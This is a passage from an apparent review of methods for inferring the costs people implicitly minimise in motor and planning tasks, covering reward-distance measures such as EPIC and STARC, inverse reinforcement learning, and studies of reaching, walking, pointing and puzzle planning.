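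This is strong evidence against the simpler model, but that model includes more than the instructed cost. It also assumes that people know how long each route takes and that they follow the Boltzmann rule. If people don't believe that the hilly route takes 10 minutes, adding a weight for hills will improve the fit just as much.

Researchers usually don't allow estimated effort costs to be negative. For someone who doesn't mind effort at all, random error then pushes the estimate above zero about half the time, so a positive estimate alone doesn't show that a person minds effort.

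*An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* built the instructed cost into its model. Eight participants pushed and pulled a handle to steer a cursor that moved steadily across a screen. They earned 100 points for hitting the target at the far side, and lost points in proportion to the square of their miss. The researchers set the model's penalty for the final position to match these points. They estimated the noise in each person's movements and six other weights, on things such as force and speed. If all six weights were zero, the person would care only about points.

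### The loss from acting on the other cost

A difference between two costs may not matter much. For example, someone who hates hills will behave exactly as instructed in a flat town. *Regret* measures how much the difference matters in a given task. It is the loss, under one cost, from doing what is best under the other.

Consider again the person with *c* = 2 who starts 10 millimetres from the target. The instructed cost counts only the squared gap.

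| Behaviour | Total under the instructed cost | Total under the person's own cost |
|---|---|---|
| Close the whole gap at once | 100 | 300 |
| Close half of the gap at each step | 133 | 200 |

The person loses 33 units by the experimenter's standard when they halve the gap, but would lose 100 units by their own standard if they followed the instruction exactly. An experimenter who wants to know how much effort affected performance needs the first figure, and an engineer building a machine to act for this person needs the second.

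Shaping the cost doesn't affect regret, but noise in people's vision and movement does affect their scores. To avoid mistaking clumsiness for a preference, the comparison should be between simulated people who have the same eyesight and unsteadiness of hand but follow different costs.

In the simplest setting of the handle study, people scored an average of 99.95 points out of 100, missing by about a millimetre, so their regret under the instructed cost was almost zero. The points depended only on where the cursor ended up, and there are many ways to get it there, so people could save effort without losing points. The effort weights in this setting mostly describe how people chose among equally good ways of following the instruction. This is a much weaker mismatch than a lag that lowers the score.

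Regret also depends on the task. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a machine that has learned the order A, C, B. The machine goes to A, so its regret is zero. If A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

### A distance between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues' *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) compares two reward functions directly, without first working out the best behaviour for each. It removes the effects of shaping and scale, then measures how well the functions agree.

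To remove shaping, it replaces each reward with a standardised version:

standardised *R*(*s*,*a*,*s′*) = *R*(*s*,*a*,*s′*) + β × (average reward from *s′*) − (average reward from *s*) − β × (average reward overall)

Here the reward may depend on the next state *s′* as well, and the averages are over randomly drawn actions and next states. If shaping makes it more rewarding to enter a state, it also makes it less rewarding to be there afterwards, so the changes cancel out. The distance is then

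EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling one of the rewards makes no difference.

Suppose a cursor can only be on or off the target, and the instructed reward is −1 for each step that ends off it. We can shape this reward with β = 0.9 and a potential of −2 for being on the target.

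| What happens in the step | Instructed reward | Shaped reward | Either one, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor stays on the target | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cursor leaves the target | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cursor returns to the target | 0 | −1.8 | 0.5 |
| Cursor stays off the target | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The shaped reward seems to describe someone who enjoys leaving the target and hates going back. If all four kinds of step are equally common, its raw correlation with the instructed reward is −0.37. But the bonus for leaving is never worth taking, because the person is then penalised for either returning or staying away. Both functions lead to the same behaviour, and the EPIC distance between them is zero.

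Now suppose a person also loses 0.75 for every step in which they move their hand, and they move in half the steps of each kind. Their reward then has a correlation of 0.8 with the instructed reward and an EPIC distance of 0.32 from it. For someone who cares only about keeping still, the distance would be 0.71.

These distances depend on the coverage distribution. With the same effort cost, the distance falls from 0.32 to 0.21 if people move in only a tenth of the steps, and to zero if they never move. To show how serious this can be, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward that matches the true one except near a "mirage" that gives more reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.02 along random paths and almost zero along expert ones, because neither often reached the mirage. When they mixed random and expert behaviour, the distance was 0.40. They recommend covering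 a broad range of plausible transitions, so using only a participant's own movements would go against their advice.

EPIC can also detect differences that behaviour in the original task doesn't reveal. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards with an EPIC distance of 0.27. When every step goes as intended, the same path next to a cliff is optimal under both rewards. If the ground becomes slippery, a detour to avoid falling is optimal under only one of them.

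A distance of 0.27 doesn't measure how much a person would lose. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret that shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose. For the person who loses 0.75 per movement, the limit is about 286 under the instructed reward, though even staying off the target forever would lose only 10.

Skalse, Gleave and colleagues argue that EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret as they define it. Their family of measures, STARC, uses the task's real transition rule and bounds worst-case regret from above and below. STARC suits laboratory experiments, where the experimenter programmed the task and knows the rule. EPIC doesn't use the transition rule, so it is more convenient when the new situation is unknown.

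A distance also needs a benchmark, because two methods can infer different rewards from the same person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) compared a standard method with a variant for 52 people in a pedestrian task and 47 in a highway task. The rewards from the two methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the pedestrian task and 0.86 in the highway task. These correspond to distances of 0.35 and 0.27. Some of the disagreement may be due to shaping, because the correlations are between raw rewards. If the distance between an inferred reward and the instructed one is no larger than these, it may come from the choice of method.

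### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

Adding terms to an inferred cost can improve its fit to a person's movements even if the person doesn't care about any of those terms. Testing the cost on trials left out of the fit guards against fitting noise, but a wrong cost can still predict new trials of the same kind.

Gleave and colleagues tested this with the method that Fu and colleagues had proposed in 2018, which trains a reward and an agent together. The task was to steer around a wall to a goal, and the demonstrations were artificial, so the true reward was known. With two versions of the method, the agents trained alongside the reward scored −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 scored by an agent trained on the true reward. But new agents trained from scratch on the two learned rewards scored −27 and −31. The learned rewards were adequate for the situations the first agents encountered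 but poor elsewhere.

The inferred cost should predict behaviour under changed conditions better than the instructed cost alone. In the study with the handle, the weights came from the simplest setting, and the harder settings added a virtual cliff along the middle of the screen. If the cursor fell below the edge, it accelerated downwards, and people had to push hard to bring it back. In some blocks, random disturbances made a fall more likely. The points for hitting the target stayed the same.

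The inferred costs predicted the general pattern of people's behaviour in the new settings. But the researchers couldn't conclude from the quantitative results that each person had kept the same sense of effort. People's dislike of effort may have changed, or squared penalties may be the wrong way to describe it. The researchers thought the standard form of cost might not be good enough to settle the question.

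An inferred cost can also be tested by using it to predict another person's behaviour. *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait* (2025) inferred costs to explain how two people with impaired walking divided the work among their muscles, with separate weights for each leg. Costs that combined several terms predicted better than any single term, but the important terms differed between people and between legs. Each person's own cost also predicted better than the cost inferred from the other person. The two may have different preferences, or the weights may compensate for errors in the model of each leg.

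Even when a cost predicts behaviour correctly, other costs may make the same prediction. Berret and colleagues note that models based on quite different costs all predict nearly straight hand paths when people reach for a point. They therefore asked people to reach out and touch a long vertical bar at any height, a task where the models differed much more in where they predicted the hand would go.

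### Testing a method on known aims

With real people, the closest equivalent to parameter recovery is to tell them what to aim for and check whether the method can infer that instruction. Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues did this in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*.

In Sadeghi and colleagues' task, a cursor drifts away from the centre of a screen unless the person moves their hand in the opposite direction, like balancing a pole. To succeed, the person has to keep the cursor on the screen for 6 seconds. They can do this by always bringing the cursor back to the centre, which the researchers call position control, or by stopping it wherever it is, which the researchers call velocity control.

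The study had 18 human participants, in three groups of six. The experimenters told one group to keep the cursor at the centre, a second to keep it still anywhere on the screen, and a third only to do their best not to fail. Sadeghi and colleagues also used recordings of two rhesus monkeys from an earlier experiment.

They simulated both strategies with a model similar to LQG, putting a large weight on either the cursor's distance from the centre or its speed. They trained a classifier to identify the strategy from the typical size of the cursor's displacement and velocity in each trial. In new simulated trials, it misclassified position control as velocity control 6.2% of the time and made the opposite error 5.5% of the time. For real trials, they accepted a label only if its probability was at least 95%, and classed the other trials as uncertain.

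The classifier was trained without any human data, but its average output over each person's trials matched the instruction for all 12 people who had received one. Sadeghi and colleagues also varied the effort cost, the delay and the noise in their simulations, and none of these changes made one strategy look like the other. This is good evidence that the method can tell the two aims apart when people have one of them.

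They then applied it to the participants whose aims they didn't know. Some of the people who had only been told not to fail seemed to prefer position control and others velocity control. One monkey also seemed to prefer position control, and another velocity control.

The reviewers mainly objected that the choice between position and velocity came from the model. The classifier can only output one of these two aims or uncertainty, so it can't identify any other aim a person might have. One reviewer estimated that possibly more than a third of all trials fell between the two patterns. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that people may mix the strategies or switch between them, but the reviewer saw no real evidence of switching. Another reviewer noted that the classifier assigned some of the instructed people's trials almost equally to both strategies, so a correct average can hide a lot of error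 in single trials.

Sadeghi and colleagues replied that they had deliberately studied the two extremes and don't claim their model is the "ground truth". Their simulations suggest that starting the cursor away from the centre would separate the strategies more clearly, but they haven't tested this with people.

For the uninstructed group, neither strategy conflicts with the instruction. They were told only to keep the cursor on the screen, not where on the screen it should be or how fast it should move. The method can therefore show how these people handled what the instruction left unspecified, but not that they departed from it.

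### Showing people the cost

In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) left less room for interpretation by displaying the cost itself. Participants saw a circle whose radius was the current cost and were told to "keep this circle as small as possible".

In the simplest version, the person sets a number *h* with the mouse, the machine sets a number *m*, and the cost is ½*h*² + ½*m*². The machine doesn't know this formula and has to find the best values from what the person does. In some trials it makes *m* rise and fall with *h*, so that the person can correct the machine's value by moving the mouse. Suppose the machine has the right value for *h* but its value for *m* is 0.6 too high. The person gets the smallest circle by moving *h* down by 0.3, which also brings *m* down to 0.3. The machine takes 0.3 as its new estimate for *m* and repeats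 the process, so the error halves each time.

Isa and colleagues tested 80 people on this version and 20 on each of three versions where the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. The machine's estimates approached the minimum in all four versions.

This method avoids the inverse problem, so it can't tell us whether people added a cost of their own. Isa and colleagues describe the prescribed cost as a key limitation. They chose it because it left "no uncertainty" about what people were trying to minimise, but displaying a cost only establishes what people were instructed to minimise. Holding a mouse in one place rather than another also takes hardly any extra effort, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal an effort cost. The experiment also excluded people who failed to get close to the best position in five attempts at a check, so the remaining participants could and would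 follow the displayed cost.

### What a claim of mismatch has to rule out

Before concluding that someone's implicit cost differs from the instructed one, a researcher should rule out these explanations:

- **Units, scale or shaping.** The difference should remain when the researcher expresses it as an exchange rate, as regret or as a standardised distance.
- **A vague instruction.** The person may have chosen freely where the instruction left them a choice, or may have understood "error" differently. Displaying the cost or the points reduces this risk.
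- **Poor eyesight, unsteady movement or delay.** The researcher should measure these separately, or vary them and check that the inferred cost stays the same.
- **A false belief about the task.** Changing the stakes can help to separate this from effort.
- **Unfinished learning.** In the study with the handle, people took about 100 trials to settle down, so the researchers analysed only the last 200 successful trials in each block.
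- **The choice of method.** Another reasonable method should find a similar difference in the same data, and the method should recover known costs from simulations and known instructions from people.
- **A list of costs that is too short.** If the model allows only effort, any departure from the instruction will look like effort. The researcher should compare other costs, in a task where they predict different behaviour.
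- **A cost that only describes the original data.** The inferred cost should predict behaviour in a new setting better than the instructed cost does.

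## What people minimise when they walk, reach and throw

Experimenters who ask people to follow a path rarely say how far they may stray from it to avoid an obstacle, and those who ask people to touch a bar may not say where. People have to decide for themselves, and much of what researchers have inferred about walking, reaching and throwing describes these decisions. Cases where people go against a completely clear instruction are harder to find.

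### Walking through a virtual room

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, analysed how 25 students walked across a virtual room while wearing a headset. A grey path on the floor led to a goal. The room also contained 12 blue spheres as targets and 12 red cubes as obstacles. An object disappeared when a student walked into it.

The students received four sets of instructions, always in this order:

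1. Follow the path.
2. Follow the path and avoid the obstacles.
3. Follow the path and collect the targets.
4. Do all three.

The students crossed the room four times under each set of instructions, with a new path and arrangement of objects each time. They earned no money or points. Walking into an object mentioned in the instructions set off a fanfare if it was a target or a buzzer if it was an obstacle. Walking into any other object made a soft pop. The experimenters asked the students to walk normally but give some priority to the parts of the task mentioned in the instructions, without specifying exact weights.

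Standard inverse reinforcement learning struggles with this task because it needs a value for every possible arrangement of objects. In 2013, Constantin Rothkopf and Dana Ballard introduced *modular* IRL, which treats each kind of object as a separate small task and adds up the values. They tested it on a simulated walker that considered only the nearest object of each kind. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to several objects at once, and estimated a discount factor as well as a reward for each kind:

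value of a step = sum over all objects of *r* × β^distance

Here distance is how far away the object would be after the step. Each kind of object has its own reward *r*, which is negative for obstacles, and its own discount factor β. The path counts as a row of waypoints that disappear once the person visits them. The probability of a step follows the Boltzmann rule.

When the students had to do all three tasks, the average estimates were about −0.42 for an obstacle, with a β of 0.68, and 0.18 for a target, with a β of 0.77. If we measure distance in the model's grid squares of 57 centimetres, an obstacle one square away contributes −0.29 and a target one square away contributes 0.14. The obstacle's influence fades faster, so beyond about seven squares, or 4 metres, the target matters more.

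The discount factor may also partly reflect effort. The model has no penalty for walking, so a student who dislikes extra steps will seem to discount distant targets heavily.

### How far the students departed from the instructions

The inferred rewards mostly matched the instructions. Obstacles had more weight when the students' task was to avoid them, and targets had more weight when the task was to collect them. But obstacles kept some weight even when they were irrelevant to the task, and students left the path to get around them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is a habit carried over from real obstacles. It hardly breaks the instructions, though, because avoiding obstacles is part of walking normally.

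Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the rewards carried over from one set of instructions to another. They took the obstacle reward from the second set and the target reward from the third, averaged the two path rewards, and rescaled all three to add up to 1, ignoring the minus sign for obstacles. The resulting rewards were very close to those they estimated directly from the fourth set.

| | Combined from the second and third sets | Estimated from the fourth set |
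|---|---|---|
| Targets | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| Obstacles | 0.415 | 0.422 |
| Path | 0.408 | 0.398 |

The discount factors also agreed to within about 0.01. This suggests that the students weighed each part of the task in much the same way whatever else they had to do. However, these are averages over 25 people, and the averages could agree even if individual students changed their weights. The rewards for objects that the instructions didn't mention were not stable.

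To find out how much the inferred rewards add, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the instructed ones. They built an agent with a reward of 1 for the path and for relevant targets, −1 for relevant obstacles and 0 for everything else. At each step, they placed both models where the student was and measured the angle between each model's chosen direction and the student's. They trained the models on three of the student's crossings and tested them on the fourth.

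| Instructions | Average error with instructed rewards | Average error with inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 17.66° | 17.94° |
| Path and obstacles | 27.66° | 27.39° |
| Path and targets | 29.97° | 26.98° |
| All three | 29.80° | 27.65° |

The inferred rewards reduced the error by at most 10%, and for the first two sets of instructions the differences were well within the margin of error. By this measure, the mismatch between the instructed and implicit costs was small or undetectable unless targets were involved.

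Even the improvement with targets may not mean that the students departed from the instructions. The experimenters never said that a target was worth as much as a waypoint on the path, so the equal rewards were the researchers' own interpretation of the instructions. The students seem to have valued targets less than half as much as the path, which is a reasonable interpretation of "some priority".

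The comparison could also understate the mismatch. Someone who sidesteps a single cube differs from the agent with instructed rewards for only a few steps, which barely changes an average over the whole crossing. When Zhang and colleagues counted how many objects each model hit, the inferred rewards matched people more closely. The instructed agent also had an advantage because its discount factors came from the students' behaviour, so it could treat the path as more important than nearby objects by discounting it less.

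Both models were still wrong by 18 to 30 degrees on average, so they resemble each other more than they resemble the students. Part of this error arises because the models were limited to 16 directions. An ordinary Bayesian method without modules did much worse, with errors of 51 to 60 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. It had to learn from only about 100 decisions per crossing.

### Reaching for a bar

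The bar task of Berret and colleagues gave people even more choice, because they could touch the bar at any height. Twenty people sat in front of the 2.5-metre bar, closed their eyes and touched it quickly with a fingertip in a single movement. Each person did this 20 times from each of five starting postures.

Most people kept returning to the same part of the bar, although the instructions didn't require it. To explain their choice, Berret and colleagues took eight costs proposed by earlier researchers, including mechanical energy, the forces at the joints and several kinds of smoothness. A search routine tried different weightings of these costs. For each weighting, it calculated the best movement from every posture and compared it with the person's average movement.

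On average, mechanical energy made up about 40% of the inferred cost, and smoothness of the joint movements about 35%. Fifteen of the 20 people clearly combined the two. Two others touched the bar at very different heights from one trial to the next, and the method found no energy term for either. This is reassuring, because someone trying to save energy wouldn't reach to a different height each time.

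The main evidence for a mixture is that each cost alone leads to errors that the other corrects. Minimising joint acceleration, one measure of smoothness, predicted the height of the touch to within about 5 centimetres, but it predicted a path that curved the wrong way for two of the postures. Minimising energy predicted paths that curved the right way but too much, and it missed the height by about 11 centimetres. A fixed mixture of the two missed the height by about 8 centimetres and was the only model to predict the curvature well.

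None of this conflicts with the instruction. Berret and colleagues also point out that a theory in which people can combine any costs could explain almost any result. They limited this risk by considering only costs with a physical meaning that other researchers had already proposed.

### A second analysis of the same reaches

*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) reached a different conclusion from the same experiment. It credits the recordings to Berret and colleagues, and the bar, the five postures and the 20 trials per posture all match. However, it analyses 15 people instead of 20 and gives no reason. Berret and colleagues had found a clear mixture in 15 people, but we don't know whether these are the same 15.

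The new analysis lets the weights change during the movement. It divides each reach into windows of about two samples and gives each of seven costs its own weight in every window. If the recordings kept their original 100 samples a second, a typical reach of 0.7 seconds has about 245 weights, compared with eight in the original analysis. Joint acceleration dominated the inferred cost, especially near the start and end of the reach. Changes in the forces at the joints mattered somewhat in the middle, and energy mattered little.

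A single set of these changing weights, shared by all 15 people and all five postures, predicted the joint angles with an average error of about 12.5 degrees. That is about 20% lower than the average error of about 15.7 degrees with the fixed weights from 2011. The researchers report an improvement of 27.65%, but this relies on an overall error of 11.17 degrees, which doesn't match their results for the five postures. They also give 11.17 degrees as the error for a single posture, so the overall figure may be a copying mistake. Fitting separate weights to each person didn't reduce the average error below 12.5 degrees, which suggests that differences between people's weights mattered little for predicting these movements.

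The two analyses probably differ on energy for several reasons. Berret and colleagues fitted the shape of the hand's path, while the new analysis fitted the angles and speeds of the joints. People took longer to slow down than the 2011 mixture predicted, so a method that also has to match speeds will tend to favour costs that improve the timing. A smoothness penalty whose weight rises and falls during the reach may also reproduce curves that would require an energy term if the weights were fixed. The two analyses also used different lists of candidate costs.

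The 2026 researchers offer two other explanations. The first is that Berret and colleagues used pivot normalisation, which fixed one weight at 1. This is not very convincing, because fixing one weight mostly sets the scale. The fixed weight was also the one for joint acceleration, so fixing it should have favoured acceleration over energy. The second is that many combinations of costs fit equally badly when the errors are large. This is a better argument, but it also applies to the 2026 analysis, which is still wrong by 12.5 degrees on average.

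The choice of method can make such disagreements worse. One popular shortcut checks how nearly the recorded movement satisfies the mathematical conditions for being optimal, without calculating the best movement. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) warn that even a very small amount of noise can lead this shortcut to completely different weights. Neither analysis of the bar task used it. Bečanović and colleagues propose a version of the full search that was about 15 times faster on simulated reaches and tolerated very large amounts of noise.

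In both analyses, people prefer smooth joint movements. To test whether people also try to save energy, an experimenter could strap a weight to the forearm. This would change the energy each movement requires, but not the best movement for someone who cares only about joint acceleration.

### How bad is a large miss?

The usual assumption is that people minimise squared error, which makes a 10-millimetre error 100 times as bad as a 1-millimetre one. In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert tested this with a pointing task in which they added lopsided noise to the result.

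Suppose the noise moves a cursor 1 centimetre to the left on 80% of trials and 4 centimetres to the right on the other 20%. These shifts average zero, so a person who minimises squared error should aim straight at the target. A person who minimises absolute error should aim 1 centimetre to the right, which gives a perfect hit on 80% of trials and a miss of 5 centimetres on the rest. If the penalty is the error to the power 1.7, the best aim is about 0.4 centimetres to the right. The experimenter can therefore work out the shape of the penalty from how far people shift their aim.

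Körding and Wolpert found that people's behaviour was fitted well by a penalty that grows as the size of the miss raised to a power of about 1.67. A penalty shaped like an upside-down bell curve also fitted. It levels off as misses get larger, so a miss of 5 centimetres is nearly as bad as any larger miss.

Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*, tested which of these shapes carries over to a much noisier task. They asked 24 people to keep a cursor as close as possible, on average, to a slowly moving line. Participants controlled the cursor by tensing their forearm muscles, using skin sensors like those that control prosthetic hands. Even without added noise, their typical error was about a centimetre, compared with a quarter of a millimetre in the pointing task.

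The median power was 1.69, almost the same as before. The bell curve fitted about as well, but only after its width grew from about 2 centimetres to 17. If people had kept the narrow curve from the pointing task, they would have treated most of their large errors as equally bad. Sensinger and colleagues therefore prefer the power function, which needs no adjustment for the size of the errors.

This is better evidence for a general penalty shape than a good fit within a single task would be. But the two experiments involved different people, so they don't show that any one person kept the same penalty. The instruction may also have influenced the power of 1.69, which falls between absolute error (a power of 1) and squared error (a power of 2). Someone who hears "as close as possible on average" could try to make the errors cancel out, which gives the same aim as squared error, or to make the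 average distance small, which gives the same aim as absolute error.

### Overshooting and falling short

Sensinger and colleagues considered only symmetric penalties, in which an error counts the same in either direction. They varied the direction of the skew at random, so any preference for one side would have tended to cancel out. A symmetric penalty is less plausible in a throwing task, because overshooting takes more effort than falling short and may bother people more.

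*Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2025) compared symmetric and asymmetric costs using published data from five tasks. People threw bean bags, slid a virtual puck, produced a given force, reproduced a time interval or reproduced a distance by cycling. The paper extended the earlier model of single actions, such as throws, to combine the data from everyone in a task, so the comparison no longer depended on fitting each person separately.

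Asymmetric costs fitted better than squared error in all five tasks, and the best-fitting cost included effort in four of them. This is fairly strong evidence against plain squared error, since the tasks have little in common apart from asking people to match some quantity. The evidence about how much people mind effort is weaker, because the inferred effort cost in the puck task was low and the group estimates for the puck and force tasks were uncertain.

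In the force task, too, effort and prior belief seem hard to tell apart. According to the model, people expected the experimenters to ask for larger forces than they actually did. People may really have expected this, or the model may have overestimated the cost of effort.

### Costs at the edge of a cliff

*An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* includes a handle study that inferred effort weights without the virtual cliff. Those weights predicted the general pattern of eight people's behaviour above the cliff, but got the amounts wrong.

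| Setting | Furthest distance above the cliff edge (people / predicted) | Strongest downward force (people / predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| No cliff | 2.6 / 2.6 cm | 7 / 4 N |
| Cliff | 2.6 / 3.1 cm | 12 / 8 N |
| Cliff, some random disturbance | 7.0 / 8.9 cm | 50 / 39 N |
| Cliff, more random disturbance | 10.0 / 11.7 cm | 59 / 52 N |

As the disturbances grew, people stayed further from the edge and pushed harder, as the models predicted. But in all three cliff settings, they stayed closer to the edge and used more force than predicted. The researchers compared each person with their own model on four such measures, which gives 32 comparisons per setting. The differences were significant in 25 comparisons with the cliff alone, and in 29 and 27 with the two levels of disturbance.

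However, people and their models also differed in 19 of the 32 comparisons without the cliff, the setting the researchers had used to infer the weights. Even there, people pushed almost twice as hard as their models predicted. Much of the mismatch may therefore come from the squared penalties rather than from a change in how people felt about effort.

The researchers also consider that people may have needed more practice, or may use different costs for different movements. They did not compare the predictions with those of a model whose cost depends only on points, although they recommend such comparisons for future work. Without one, we can't tell whether knowing a person's effort weights improved the predictions.

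### Avoiding uncertain costs

In the cliff study, the researchers had to infer how much people minded effort. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, instead set a penalty for effort in points. Six people steered a virtual ball that took one second to reach a line, while random forces pushed it sideways. They lost points for the square of their final error and for the square of the force they applied. A display showed both losses, and the experimenters told people to keep their average total loss as low as possible.

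This is about as clear as an instructed cost can be. Under it, the best correction for a ball in a given position doesn't depend on how strong the random pushes are, because future pushes are as likely to move the ball towards the centre as away from it. But most people corrected more strongly when the pushes were stronger. The difference was significant for five of the six people when the penalty on control was low, and for four when it was high.

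Nagengast and colleagues explain this as aversion to risk. In their model, people minimise approximately

average cost + θ × variance of the cost

where θ is positive for people who dislike uncertainty. Suppose that one strategy always costs 10 points, and another costs either nothing or 18 points with equal chances. The second has a lower average, 9 points, and a variance of 81. With θ = 0.02, it counts as 10.6 points, so the person chooses the first. In the experiment, correcting the ball has a predictable cost and missing the target has an unpredictable one, so someone who dislikes uncertainty will correct more. By the model's estimate, people accepted a higher average cost than necessary to avoid this uncertainty. For five of the six, the values of θ inferred at the two prices of control were consistent.

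Nagengast and colleagues considered other explanations for the effect. Simulations with imperfect sight and a delayed reaction didn't produce it. The participants' corrections made the ball hit the line at a right angle less often, so they weren't trying to achieve that.

A dislike of bodily effort could still explain at least some of the result. Nagengast and colleagues adjusted the controls so that people moved their hand about equally far whether the pushes were weak or strong. This kept the bodily effort similar, but the same hand movement applied more force to the ball when the pushes were strong, and so lost more points. Suppose a movement loses 10 points when the pushes are weak, and the effort bothers the person as much as losing another 10. Its true cost to them is double what the display shows. If the same movement applies five times the force when the pushes are strong, it loses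 250 points, and the extra 10 hardly matter. A person who doesn't mind risk but dislikes moving their hand would therefore correct more strongly under strong pushes, as people did. An experiment that changed the controls while keeping the pushes the same could test this.

Under either explanation, these people added something to a cost they could see on the screen. The result is also hard to reconcile with the power of 1.69 from the tracking task, because that power gives large errors less weight than squared error does, whereas risk aversion gives them more. Sensinger and colleagues acknowledge that they left risk out of their model and that people may become more risk-averse when an experimenter adds noise.

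### Standing still at a height

People's costs might also change when a task feels more dangerous, even if its instructions and physics stay the same. In *Fear and Anxiety Differentially Reweight Control Objectives*, Koosha, Hahne and colleagues asked people to stand still in virtual reality, either on the ground or on a platform about 20 metres up. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether people sway more or less at a height.

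Koosha and colleagues modelled the body as three segments joined at the ankle, knee and hip. Their cost has terms for moving the body's centre of mass away from its usual position, for the speed of the joints and for effort. They fixed the weight on the first term at 1 and inferred the other two weights from three seconds of standing in each condition, for the nine people with complete recordings.

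At the height, most people acted as if they cared more about limiting joint speed and less about limiting muscle effort. In one example, the weight on joint speed rose from 0.8 to 1.1, and the weight on effort fell to a thousandth of its value on the ground. This fits the idea that frightened people stiffen up. But some people's weights changed in other ways, including a lower weight on speed with a higher weight on effort. Koosha and colleagues suggest that such differences could explain why earlier studies disagreed.

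They also report that fear of heights and general anxiety were associated with different changes. This evidence is weak because they calculated 28 correlations from nine people without correcting for the number of comparisons, and we would expect one or two of those correlations to look significant by chance.

The changes in the weights are uncertain too. If effort contributed almost nothing to the total cost on the ground, even a thousandfold drop in its weight would barely affect the predicted movement. Koosha and colleagues argue that the differences between people can't be estimation noise because they used the same model and settings for everyone, but three seconds of sway could still give a poor estimate. Each person stood on the ground in four separate trials, so fitting the model separately to two of them would show how much the weights change when the height does not.

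## What people minimise when they plan and solve puzzles

According to Otto and Daw's *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, people avoid mental effort much as they avoid physical effort. A plan that looks short-sighted under the stated points may therefore be the best one once we include the effort of thinking. It may also just be a bad plan, and the two cases are hard to tell apart because thinking usually leaves no record.

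### Paying to look ahead

Falk Lieder's research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems used a task that makes some of people's thinking visible. In *Measuring the costs of planning*, Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020) proposed using Bayesian IRL to estimate how much each person minds planning. They suggested that a high cost of considering future outcomes may explain both short-sighted choices and acting without any plan. Felso (2022) used a version of the method with two costs, one for mental effort and one for looking further ahead. In *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, Felso (2024) extended the method to five costs and tested it in detail.

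In Felso's task, a person moves a spider three steps from the centre of a web to its edge, and gains or loses game dollars at each place it passes. The amounts are hidden, but the person can click to reveal any of them beforehand for 1 dollar each. The clicks show the researcher which outcomes the person considered and in what order.

Planning then becomes a sequential task of its own. The state is what the person knows about the web, and the possible actions are to reveal another place or to stop and move. Felso's model calculates the value of each click as if the person will stop planning right after it. Before the first click, every path has an expected total of zero. An outer place holds a gain or loss of 24 or 48 dollars, with all four outcomes equally likely. Half the time it is a gain, averaging 36 dollars, and the person can take that path. Otherwise they can take another path, whose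 expected total is still zero. Revealing an outer place is therefore worth 18 dollars on average.

| First place revealed | Possible gain or loss | Average benefit | After the fee | If each step of depth also costs 6 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step away | 2 or 4 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −5.50 |
| Two steps away | 4 or 8 | 3 | 2 | −10 |
| Three steps away | 24 or 48 | 18 | 17 | −1 |

To maximise the stated points, people should click the outer places first. But if looking ahead bothers someone as much as losing 6 dollars per step, every click makes them worse off, so their best plan is to move the spider without clicking at all.

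A cost of depth doesn't explain why some people look only at the nearest places, though, because even in the last column the outer places are the best ones to reveal. To explain this, the model needs some randomness or another cost. Felso's other four costs are for each click, for the distance the cursor travels, for revealing a place before the ones that lead to it, and for revealing a place before the ones beyond it.

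Felso fitted the costs to the last 20 of 40 rounds played by 122 people. On average, the inferred cost of depth was 1.16 game dollars per step, so revealing an outer place instead of a near one cost people the equivalent of about 2.3 game dollars. That is less than half a cent in real money, because every 5 game dollars earned a bonus of 1 cent.

When a single model was fitted to everyone, the best version included all five costs. But when Felso compared the models person by person, the model with only the cost of cursor distance fitted best for about 23 people, the model with only the cost of clicking fitted best for about 20, and the full model fitted best for almost nobody. A model of the whole group may need all five costs because people differ in which costs they act on, even if one or two are enough to explain each person's behaviour.

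The success of cursor distance is a problem for a method meant to measure thinking. The outer places are also the furthest away on the screen, so someone who dislikes moving the mouse looks much like someone who dislikes thinking ahead. Felso suggests changing the layout or letting people reveal places by speaking.

### Testing the inferred price of planning

In a second experiment, Felso made planning slower. The 335 participants had to wait after each click for a fixed time plus extra time for each step of depth. For example, with a fixed delay of 2 seconds and an extra 5 seconds per step, revealing an outer place took 17 seconds. A separate block had no delays.

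People revealed an average of 1.7 places per round with the delays and 3.6 without them. The average inferred cost of depth was 1.61 with the delays and 1.07 without. Felso used the inferred costs to predict whether a person had a long or short delay per step, with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy was only 51% for the fixed delay.

Flaws in the method may not fully explain the second result, because people with long fixed delays clicked about as often as people with short ones. The delays were also in seconds, while the inferred costs are in game dollars. A low inferred cost would be correct for someone who doesn't mind waiting, even if their delay was long.

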